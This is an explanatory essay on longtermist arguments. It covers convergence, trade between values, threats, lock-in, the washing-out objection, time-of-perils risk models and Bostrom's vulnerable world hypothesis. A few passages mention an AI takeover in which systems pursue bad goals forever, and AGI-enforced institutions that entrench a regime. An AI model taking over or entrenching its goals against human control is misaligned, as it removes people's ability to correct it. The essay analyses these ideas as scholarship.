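If realism is true, people might know what is good and do something else. MacAskill and Assadi imagine all power falling to a single immortal dictator, who might learn what is valuable and not care. Perhaps nobody can sincerely believe that something is good without wanting to bring it about, but a dictator who knew that moral arguments would be persuasive could still refuse to hear them, or could irreversibly commit the world's resources to the original plan.

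Less powerful people behave a little like this too. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after long reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead, but most people would still buy the present. Forethought suspects that many people would see their own ideally reflective selves as alien and wouldn't want to take orders from them.

The dictator example shows that survival doesn't guarantee a near-best future, but not how often a civilisation with many decision-makers would miss one. A defender of Bostrom could also give up the claim that survivors converge on what is best, and argue instead that competition between cultures would push them all towards one kind of society, good or bad. Nobody today could then change the quality of the future, and survival would be the only thing left to work on. MacAskill and Assadi find this hard to believe, because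 people who understood such pressures could cooperate to resist them, and a dictator with no rivals wouldn't face them.

### What very rich people would buy

There is an economic argument that even fairly selfish people will end up devoting nearly everything to moral aims. It supposes that their preferences are quasilinear, which means that they have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y adds about the same.

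Suppose a person values spending x dollars on herself at the square root of x, and giving y dollars to a moral cause at 0.0005 × y. The first dollar she spends on herself is worth 2,000 times as much to her as a dollar for the cause. Each further dollar is worth less, and once she has spent $1 million on herself, the next is worth no more to her than a dollar for the cause. She therefore gives nothing away if she has $100,000, but gives away 99.9% of her money if she has $1 billion. Our descendants could be far richer than that, and most people have at least some moral concern.

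The mathematics is right, but it shows only that the money goes to whichever desires are hardest to satisfy. Those desires may be selfish. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies as a hobby. A person who wants to be the richest alive will stop wanting more wealth once far enough ahead, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. The desires may also be moral but mistaken, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of people who spend their resources on endless temples to a favoured god.

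Billionaires' giving is a partial test of the argument. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence against the argument, because billionaires reinvest much of the other 94% rather than spending it all on themselves, and some may give it away later.

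Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. People who care about the distant future have reason to save more and perhaps to have more children, so their share of the world's wealth could grow even if they persuade nobody. But selfish or fanatical people can be patient too, and if the most important decisions come soon, the effect won't have time to build up.

### Pooling evidence and the long reflection

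A reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* defended convergence by appealing to agreement theorems, results in probability theory which show, roughly, that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing. Suppose future decision-makers want to do whatever is good but are unsure which moral theory is right. As they share what they know, the probabilities they give to each theory should converge, and so should their choices.

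Sharing information won't bring people with fixed aims to agree if, for example, one wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. Forethought doubts that many people are open-minded in the way agreement would require, since most seem to want more of the particular things they like. The theorems also assume that people start with the same prior beliefs, which are much of what is in dispute. People who begin by disagreeing about how far to trust intuition over simplicity can consider all the same arguments and still disagree.

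Some longtermists hope for a more deliberate process, the long reflection, in which humanity would first make itself safe and then put off irreversible decisions while it worked out what to value. MacAskill treats this as one possible form of viatopia, a society able to steer itself towards near-best outcomes. Another reader argued that nearly all the value of the future depends on whether such a process happens and on what share of our resources people then use as it recommends. If the process has a 50% chance of happening, people would then use 40% of resources as it recommends, and everything else adds almost no value, the expected value of a surviving future is about 20% of the value of the best feasible one.

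A long reflection would address the problem of ignorance better than any other proposal, but survival alone would not bring one about. People would have to organise it, stop anyone from seizing other star systems in the meantime, and persuade the powerful to accept conclusions they may dislike. Whoever chooses the participants may also determine the outcome. Anyone relying on a long reflection therefore has reason to work on making it happen and go well, in addition to keeping people alive. Bostrom seems to have agreed. In the same email to Beckstead, he said that creating a civilisation which could be trusted to resolve moral uncertainty, and to find compromises where it could not, seemed "a promising convergence point for action".

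### Trade between people with different values

Compromise could succeed even if people don't agree on what is best, and Forethought considers it the most likely way to reach a mostly great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify. It requires only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, to find the right view and want to act on it. A collector with a small fraction of the world's wealth could buy most of the Roman coins that show Julius Caesar, because he wants them more than their owners do. Similarly, if most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach, which would give both groups almost everything they wanted.

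In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says that people whose values take few resources to satisfy can be more hopeful, because they need only their own part of the universe to go as they wish and the rest to contain nothing repugnant.

Trade is harder when both sides always want more. They might create a hybrid, such as a society that is both blissful and wise, which would please people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom. But Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that a perfect hybrid only doubles what two equal partners would have had on their own. A hundredfold gain would require something that a hundred different value systems all regarded as close to ideal. Similar values can even make trade harder. For example, people who worship rival gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

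A better opportunity arises if everybody cares a little about the same thing. *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives each person the utility function

U = √x + 0.025 × y + (5 × 10⁻¹²) × g,

where x is spending on ordinary comforts, y is spending on private projects, such as simulated copies of oneself, and g is everybody's combined spending on a good that all of them value, such as new and flourishing civilisations. Total wealth is $100 trillion.

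| Who controls the wealth | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people each value a dollar of private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of a shared good, they can still all gain by agreeing to contribute. Each dollar a person gives up then brings $10 billion for the shared good, which is worth twice as much to that person as the private project. With fewer than 5 billion equal partners, the deal wouldn't be worth making. A lone ruler who accepted evidential decision theory could still have a reason to fund the shared good, because huge numbers of similar agents elsewhere would then probably do the same.

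Everyone would prefer that others pay for the shared good, so the deal needs enforcement, and taxation has the best record. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts might work, but found it surprisingly hard to stop free-riding. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good so that they no longer had to pay for it. And if people always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, as they roughly seem to now, working together won't increase the fraction that goes to the shared good.

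If the model is right, the preferences people share matter more than how selfish they are. If everyone had even a slight preference for the same worthless thing, nearly all the resources in the universe could go towards it.

### Unequal power and threats

Trade can't advance a view that none of the parties holds. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to the right view. A random group of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a random group of ten thousand is almost certain to include one. People who seize power are not a random sample, and may be less likely than average to have good values. Distributing power widely isn't enough, though, because a majority could ban whatever a minority values most.

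Timing also matters. If people bargained over distant galaxies today, many would give up their claims for small amounts of things they need now. Once everybody is rich, they may all want the galaxies.

People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he thinks are worthless. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of what they have even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

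A few executed threats could greatly reduce the value of the future if harms count for more than benefits. MacAskill has tentatively estimated that suffering should count four to ten times as much as happiness. Suppose people use 95% of resources well and 5% to carry out threats. If harm counts four times as much as good, the future is worth 95 − 20 = 75% of what it could have been. If harm counts ten times as much, it is worth 95 − 50 = 45%, and the future would become worse than extinction if threats used more than about 9% of resources.

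Forethought admits it has done little work on threats. Few people have published on the subject, partly because discussing threats might encourage them. It isn't clear that a legal system could reliably prevent threats, or that everybody would agree to such a system.

This pessimism might seem to favour seizing power, because if nobody else will come to share your values, the future will be good by your standards only to the extent that you control it. Forethought responds with illustrative numbers. Suppose your present share of power would secure one hundred-millionth of the value you could create if you controlled everything. If you spent your life increasing your power a hundredfold, you would secure one millionth. But if most minds would converge under good conditions, the future might already have an expected value of 8% of the best feasible one. Improving that by one part in 80,000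 would do as much good, without requiring you to seize power. The comparison assumes that the best future is worth about the same in both cases, but the gap is large enough that some error would not change the conclusion.

Thinking about trade and convergence has made MacAskill more optimistic. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of a surviving future below 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to about 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 1% of its potential, making that future as good as possible would gain 396 times as much expected value as eliminating all risk to survival. The ratio falls to 76 if a surviving future is worth 5%, and to 36 if it is worth 10%. By his own estimates, the arguments for convergence and trade have therefore removed most of the advantage in scale that improving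 the future has over ensuring survival, but the remaining advantage is still large.

One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* accepted that near-best futures are a narrow target but questioned the point of aiming for one. The reader argued that if humanity will probably miss the target, we would do better to improve our institutions and judgement so that society keeps moving towards something better. People who took this advice would still be working on the quality of the future, but they would be hoping for a smaller improvement, from 5% to 15%, say, rather than to 90%.

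### Divided territories

Even if groups never trade, some of them might use their resources well. MacAskill and Assadi think space could end up divided into territories, roughly in proportion to each group's power when settlement begins. If groups with good values control a share s of the resources and the rest create almost nothing of value, then

value of the future ≈ s × value of the best feasible future.

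Since s could be anything from 0 to 100%, the value of the future could be too. This counts against Dichotomy even if every good enough society drifts towards the best, because some territories might belong to societies that never become good enough. Individuals can divide their resources in the same way, spending some on themselves, some on what is good and some on a mistaken cause.

In this case s equals F, so small changes in s could matter a great deal. If value has a low upper limit, s matters less, because even a small share, used well, might come close to that limit, provided the other groups don't create terrible things.

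One reader thought that division might support Dichotomy. If space were divided among a vast number of groups rather than a few, their differences would average out. Nearly all surviving futures would then be worth about the same, and avoiding extinction until the division takes place would matter most.

If a million equal groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their territory well, the share of space used well will almost certainly be between 9.9% and 10.1%, and winning over one group would make no noticeable difference. Groups with a shared history would not be independent, so the true range would be wider. Averaging reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't prevent people from influencing all the groups at once. If better advice or a longer public debate before the division raised every group's chance from 10% to 11%, the value of the future would rise in the same proportion.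 The objection works only if nobody can have such a broad effect, or if the effect would wear off before the division.

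## Whether anything short of extinction lasts

According to the washing-out objection, better advice or a longer public debate will do little for the far future if the effects wear off. Laws, values and regimes have always changed eventually, but extinction is permanent because it leaves nobody to reverse it. A longtermist could therefore accept everything MacAskill says about how much better the future might be and still work only on survival, on the grounds that nothing else we do will affect that future.

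In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney's test for escaping the objection is much like Ord's test for enhancements. An improvement has to last, and it must be one that would not soon have happened anyway. He uses "persistence scepticism" for the view that most attempts to shape the far future fail this test. He attributes these failures more to ignorance than to lack of power, since someone who knew the odds of every consequence could write a book of instructions for world leaders with enough new theorems and correct predictions to make them obey.

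Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, models how ignorance affects an altruist's decisions. She receives estimates of an action's effects, and the estimates of later effects are noisier. Suppose she initially expects the action to have no effect, then receives an estimate that it will do 10 units of good in some future year. If the estimate is as uncertain as her initial belief, she should expect 5 units. If its variance is 99 times as large, she should expect only 0.1. If the noise grows quickly enough over time, the far future stops affecting her decision.

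But constant change doesn't by itself make effects fade. Tarsney imagines a society whose values get better or worse at random, with equal chances of each. If somebody improves them by one step today, their expected level is one step higher at every later date. The effect fades only if something pulls societies back towards where they would have been. If this pull removes a tenth of the remaining improvement each century, the total benefit is about the same as keeping the full improvement for ten centuries.

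### What the objection would support

*Beyond Existential Risk* points out that persistence scepticism would justify a narrower rule instead of Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi call this rule Max-PS, and it says to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. A permanent dictatorship is an existential catastrophe on most definitions, but someone who thinks no regime can last has no long-term reason to fear a dictatorship.

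Work on AI alignment aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of it would also lose its long-term justification, because an AI takeover would probably still leave a civilisation that humans had originated. Yet alignment is the highest priority on Ord's list in *The Precipice*. Longtermists who took the objection seriously would have to give up much of their current work, unless they could justify it by its benefits to people alive today.

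A sceptic might answer that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) replies that this judges the quality of a distant civilisation, which the sceptic had said nobody could predict or influence. If we can judge that AI rule would be worse in the long run, we might also be able to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be worse. The sceptic could say that human futures resemble one another much more than they resemble an AI future, but they may still differ greatly in value. And anyone who fears an AI takeover because the systems would pursue bad goals forever already accepts that goals can last forever.

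Even the effects of extinction might not last, because another species or aliens might take our place. Forethought estimates only about a 25% chance that human extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. A sceptic who expects all civilisations to be equally good should therefore value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nothing could replace us.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, applies the objection to work on extinction as well. He supposes that humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years, and that the Earth is worth X a year with humans, X/100 a year if we die out peacefully and leave the dolphins to thrive, and X/200 a year if we wreck the planet when we destroy ourselves. Over a billion years, the Earth is then worth about 5 million X if we carry on and 10 million X if we die out peacefully now, so we should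 die out now.

The example depends on our being almost certain to destroy ourselves. If there were even a 0.5% chance that humanity would last the whole billion years, staying would be as good as leaving. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that a gentler species might evolve in our place and last longer than we would. He doesn't want anybody to act on the example. He thinks we know nothing useful about which actions would help in a billion years, because such stories are easy to invent and we have no good way to choose between them. He still supports work on AI risk and climate change, because it is plausibly good over the next thousand years.

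### Institutions enforced by AI

The case against persistence scepticism is that the causes of past change could disappear. Societies have changed so much because rulers die, can't choose exactly what their successors will value, and can't build institutions that will reliably carry out their wishes. Forethought argues that technology could remove each of these limits, perhaps within our lifetimes. Past change would then be poor evidence that societies will keep changing.

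In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe the main mechanism for lock-in. A dominant country that wants its constitution to last forever could train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. The country could give the AGI authority over military and police robots, watch for anyone building robots loyal to something else, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working copies learn and change, it could reload the original to check that they still have the same goal. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

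Unlike any earlier government, this system can be copied exactly. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of failing in a given century, the failures are independent, and the AGI replaces any copy that fails. With ten copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is one in 10²⁰. Over a billion years, the chance of this happening at least once is about one in ten trillion. But extra copies don't protect against a flaw that every copy shares. The scheme also requires people to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend and to verify that they have done so, and nobody can yet do either reliably.

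Even without a dominant power, two countries could bind themselves to a permanent treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's AI systems. Such treaties might be attractive because they would spare both sides a war or an arms race.

Values could also last because the people who hold them live indefinitely. Forethought suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have done so, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who could design new minds could create a population that sincerely approved of them, so they would not need copies or even much surveillance.

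This last mechanism doesn't require a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a democracy that gave every new mind the moral views of its day might unintentionally end that progress. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a community could expect its members to lock in their disgust at some forbidden opinion.

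Finally, some of the things that used to overthrow regimes might stop happening. Once people have discovered nearly everything, no new invention will upset the balance of power. Better forecasting would save leaders from many mistakes and natural disasters, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

### Territory that nobody can take

The division of space is the other mechanism that *Beyond Existential Risk* considers most plausible. A group that holds a star system may be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, who would struggle to hit a precise target from light years away. Defenders could also surround themselves with protective clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defence is this much easier than attack, the first division of space could last indefinitely.

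A rule of first come, first served in space would most benefit whoever is strongest when settlement begins, and an auction whoever is richest. Settlement could begin soon after an AI-driven burst of technological progress. Forethought estimates that the sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

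History gives some reason to doubt that defenders would keep their advantage. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way past them, so the advantage would have to last until there was nothing left to invent. The argument also has a gap, because secure borders fix who owns a territory but not what the owners want. Suppose groups with good values get 21% of space instead of 20%. If every society's values then drift until they are unrelated to its original ones, the extra percentage point is eventually worth nothing, even though no border has moved. Secure territory preserves values only when combined with something else, such as very long lives, designed descendants or institutions enforced by AI.

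### From ten years to permanent rule

An event can have permanent effects even if it happens before any of these technologies exist. Forethought imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use the ten years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure forty. Forethought calls this process "lock-in escape velocity". *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a shorter version, in which a dictator stays in power just long enough to reach AGI and then uses it to make the regime permanent.

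If leaders start by planning ten years ahead and double that horizon at each stage, they need 27 stages to cover a billion years. With a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they have only about a 6% chance of getting through them all. If their chance of failure instead starts at 10% and halves at every stage, they have about an 81% chance. So the leaders have to become more secure as they go, as well as planning further ahead. They might manage this if each stage gave them better technology for holding on to power.

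The same process could preserve good values. The framers of the US Constitution wrote down liberal ideas that have lasted, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States leads in developing superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those ideas, the framers will have shaped the far future in a direction they would have liked. But they could hardly have foreseen how this would happen, and the objection is partly about what people can predict.

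Forethought expects many people to try to entrench their values. Once medicine can extend life indefinitely, selfish rulers will have as much reason as ideologues to stay in power. Refusing to entrench good values might also look reckless, since somebody else could entrench bad ones. There have been plenty of attempts in the past. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. But some of Forethought's examples failed. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, but Elizabeth I outlawed Mass a few years later.

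*Beyond Existential Risk* puts the chance of lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. Forethought expects the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possibilities are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. These are personal judgements, but the case for improving the future's quality doesn't depend on lock-in being likely. If there is a 5% chance of lock-in this century, and an action would make the future 1% better if lock-in happened, the expected improvement is 0.05%. This is worth as much, by Ord's formula for enhancements, as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.04%, which many people would be proud to achieve.

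### Learning, chance and the historical record

Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could permanently bind future people who are as creative and intelligent as longtermists hope. A system too rigid to learn might also fail when it faced a danger its designers had not foreseen, while one that could learn might change its goals. Checking against the original helps with accidental changes, but it helps less if new evidence gives the AGI, or the people it serves, a good reason to read the constitution differently.

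Defenders of lock-in can partly avoid this problem, because values can include instructions for how to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count a feature of the world as locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much smaller, even if it keeps changing within that range. Forethought therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". Lasting effects are more likely under this wider concept, but they are also harder to use. If a constitution will develop over millions of years in ways its drafters can't foresee, they may have little idea whether it will do better than the alternative.

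An effect could also wash out by chance, and even small risks add up over time. Schwitzgebel calculates that an effect with a 50% chance of washing out each century has a one in 2 to the power of ten million chance of lasting a billion years. He then grants, for the sake of argument, a 1% chance that we lock in good values and nearly eliminate existential risk within 10,000 years, after which the effect has only a 1% chance of washing out every million years. Even if this happens and the effect has survived until then, its chance of lasting the full billion years is only 0.004%.

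The arithmetic is correct, but the effect would also do good in all the years before it ended. At a loss of 1% every million years, it would last about 100 million years on average. Multiplying that by the 1% chance of getting that far still gives an expected length of a million years. Schwitzgebel argues only against giving weight to what happens more than a billion years from now, and a longtermist could concede that and still have an enormous future to care about. The rate of loss is harder to believe, because it amounts to about one in a million per century. No human institution has had a rate nearly that low, so the case depends entirely on the new mechanisms working.

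Economists have looked for very long-lasting effects in history. Some have found, for example, that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs tend to hold more traditional views about women's work. Critics reply that neighbouring places resemble one another in many ways, which can make unrelated things look connected, and that random patterns often produce equally strong correlations. Even if the effects are real, they cover a few thousand years in which nobody could copy a mind or store its goals. They are more relevant to how much earlier events, such as the writing of the US Constitution, influence which values people eventually lock in.

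Some people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, called his own earlier treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in most important century*, published on Cold Takes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much more detail, but nobody can test the mechanism until the technology exists.

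### If the risk never goes away

An improvement that lasts as long as civilisation does may still not last very long. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think existential risk is high should expect a short future, and so should see less value in protecting it.

He begins with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

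v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20% each century, the future is worth four centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

Suppose a project removes a tenth of this century's risk but can't affect later centuries. The risk falls from 20% to 18%, so the chance of surviving this century rises by two percentage points. Surviving it is worth five centuries, this one and an expected four more, so the gain is 2% of five centuries, or a tenth of a century. Removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century. A project that reduced the risk by a trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad thinks that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

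Reducing the risk is worth less if pessimists are right about how high it is. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if it starts at 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it starts at 20%. The earlier conclusion, that pessimists have more reason to work on survival, relied on different assumptions. Ord assumed that the danger comes soon, if at all, and that a long future follows if we avoid it. In Thorstad's model, people who escape one danger immediately face another.

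The same reasoning applies to improving the future's quality. If the future is worth only four centuries, a permanent 1% improvement gains 0.04 of a century. A permanent improvement would have to be 2.5% to match removing a tenth of this century's risk. Ord's formula gives the same figure for raising the chance of survival from 80% to 82%. This supports MacAskill's reply that later risk doesn't favour either kind of work, though it makes both less valuable compared with helping people now. Thorstad himself suggests that uncertainty about the length of the future should lower the value of other long-term improvements.

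Value might also grow as humanity does. The table assumes a risk of 20% per century and measures value in units of the present century's value. The middle column gives Thorstad's figures, and the last column follows from his formulas.

| How the value of a century grows | Removing a tenth of this century's risk | A permanent 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 0.2 |
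| With the square of time | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 24.2 |

We might expect value to grow with the cube of time if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed. A gain of sixty centuries is large, but far smaller than Bostrom's galaxies full of people. Spreading the effort over time doesn't help much either. If value doesn't grow, removing a tenth of the risk in every future century gains just over half a century.

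### The time of perils

Most longtermists reply that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations pass through a dangerous period when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. If ours gets through this "time of perils", it may be safe for a very long time.

Let the period last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let W be the expected value of the safe future that follows. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains

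f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × W.

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is never worth more than one century. The second part covers the safe future and can be huge if W is huge and N is small. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% a century, W is 999 centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk then gains 16 centuries and a permanent 1% improvement gains 6.4, so the comparison is still the same.

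Thorstad calculates the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk under other assumptions, again measuring the gain in centuries and assuming a 20% risk during the time of perils.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

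So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect both. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than greater unity could explain, since a country with 5% of the world's people would care about at most twenty times as many if it cared about everyone. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk nearly disappears. Thorstad objects that in the model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of it seems to come from new technology. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

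Settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, or from terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safe from one another, but building them would take many thousands of years, so the dangerous period would not be short.

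Extinction risk must have been low for most of human history, or we probably wouldn't be here, so a high risk today is unusual and might be a temporary "time of perils". A longtermist doesn't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% would expect to gain about 16 centuries from removing a tenth of this century's risk, even if there were nothing to gain in the other 90% of cases. Using a different model, Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is strong if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views about the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Thornley notes that Tarsney assumes a constant rate of disruption in the far future, which is compatible with risk falling before then.

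Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage every other risk, because he considers it too complicated to settle in a paper. Many longtermists find this the most convincing reason to expect safety, but it relies on the same kind of permanence that persistence sceptics deny. For the risk to stay at 0.01% a century, that power would have to stay in control, and keep intending to protect us, for about a million years. It could affect how well people live for just as long.

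## When reducing risk makes the surviving future worse

A single power able to keep civilisation safe for a million years could also decide how people live throughout that time. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi illustrate this worry with a numerical example they call Strong World Government.

### A government that costs more than it saves

In the example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite. Uniting would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

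Suppose that the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government, and ignore every other risk. The two expected values are

without the government: 99% × 1 = 0.99,

with the government: 100% × 0.95 = 0.95.

Forming the government would do as much damage as raising the risk of extinction from 1% to 5%. It would still be the right choice under maxipok, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe on any of the usual definitions.

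The example gives a general rule. Let P be the chance of survival without some safety measure, P′ the chance with it, and L the share of the future's value that the measure destroys for good. The measure is worth taking when P′ × (1 − L) is greater than P, which means that

L < (P′ − P) ÷ P′.

Reducing a risk is worth a permanent loss only if the loss is smaller than the rise in the chance of survival divided by the new chance of survival. In Strong World Government, that limit is 1%, but the loss is 5%. If the government instead removed a 20% risk, raising survival from 80% to 100%, the limit would be 20% and people should accept the 5% loss.

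As with Ord's enhancements, an extra percentage point of survival is worth more to someone who thinks survival is unlikely. But even if the government raised the chance of survival from 20% to 21%, the largest loss worth accepting would be 4.8% of the surviving future's value, so people should narrowly reject a government that made that future 5% less valuable.

### How long the harm and the danger last

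The conclusion reverses if the harm is temporary. Suppose the future will last a million equally valuable years, and the world government lowers value by 5% for only one century. The loss is then 5% of one ten-thousandth of the future's value, so the expected value is 0.999995 with the government, compared with 0.99 without it. Even if that century were worth nothing, the expected value with the government would be 0.9999. A 5% loss would have to last 200,000 years to cancel out the gain in safety.

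Voters would not know how long such a government would last. If the 5% loss would either be permanent or end soon, the government is worth having as long as the chance of permanence is below 20%. The objection to it therefore depends on the claim that institutions can become permanent, and anyone who thinks their effects always fade should vote in favour.

The government's permanence can also be an advantage. MacAskill and Assadi specify a 1% risk this century and don't mention the risk in later centuries. If the same risk returned every century until somebody invented a defence, the chance of surviving without the government would be just over 95% after five centuries and about 94% after six. A government that kept everyone safe throughout would be the better choice if the danger lasted six centuries or more. If the danger never ended, humanity could expect to last only about 99 more centuries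 without the government, whereas with it humanity could have the whole million years at 95% of their value.

In Strong World Government, the government therefore outlasts the danger it protects against. Such cases may be common, because new technologies often become less dangerous as people develop protection against them, while governments tend to look for new reasons to exist. But a defender of the world government could reasonably ask why the terrorists would give up after a hundred years.

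### Inventions that might require surveillance

The example is imaginary, but Bostrom has described conditions under which the world might need something like it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one so far by luck.

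Nuclear weapons are his main example. To make one, a country needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. But nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be so hard to make. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and they could not realistically have removed glass and metal from the world. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

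Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

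Bostrom considers several milder remedies and finds them incomplete. Censorship fails when somebody else rediscovers the secret. Threats of punishment don't work on people who are willing to die. Better education or mental health care might reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, but one person with a sufficiently powerful weapon is enough. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Researchers can also develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, but this won't solve the problem permanently if attack stays easier than defence.

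That leaves two ways to make the world safe in general. One is preventive policing so effective that almost nobody could carry out a plan for mass destruction. The other is global governance strong enough to settle the most dangerous conflicts between states. Policing alone would not be enough if a new weapon gave an overwhelming advantage to whichever country struck first, because the danger would then come from governments. And if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, global governance might be necessary to make every country police its own citizens.

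Bostrom illustrates how intensive the policing might be by imagining that everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of the world's annual output.

Bostrom concedes that despotic governments could use better surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it to leave dissenters nowhere to hide. People who knew that everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, the rulers might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Even an unused surveillance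 system would make oppression easier, and Bostrom says that building one for "turnkey totalitarianism" creates a risk whether or not anyone intends to use it.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He says only that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, in proportion to its probability, and that people must weigh this reason against everything else. Readers disagree about whether he advocates such policies. In a discussion of the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, one participant complained that the essay treated him as an advocate of policies he only analyses. That is fair to his argument, although he writes in his own list of policy implications that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance for a general defence against the easiest kinds of mass destruction.

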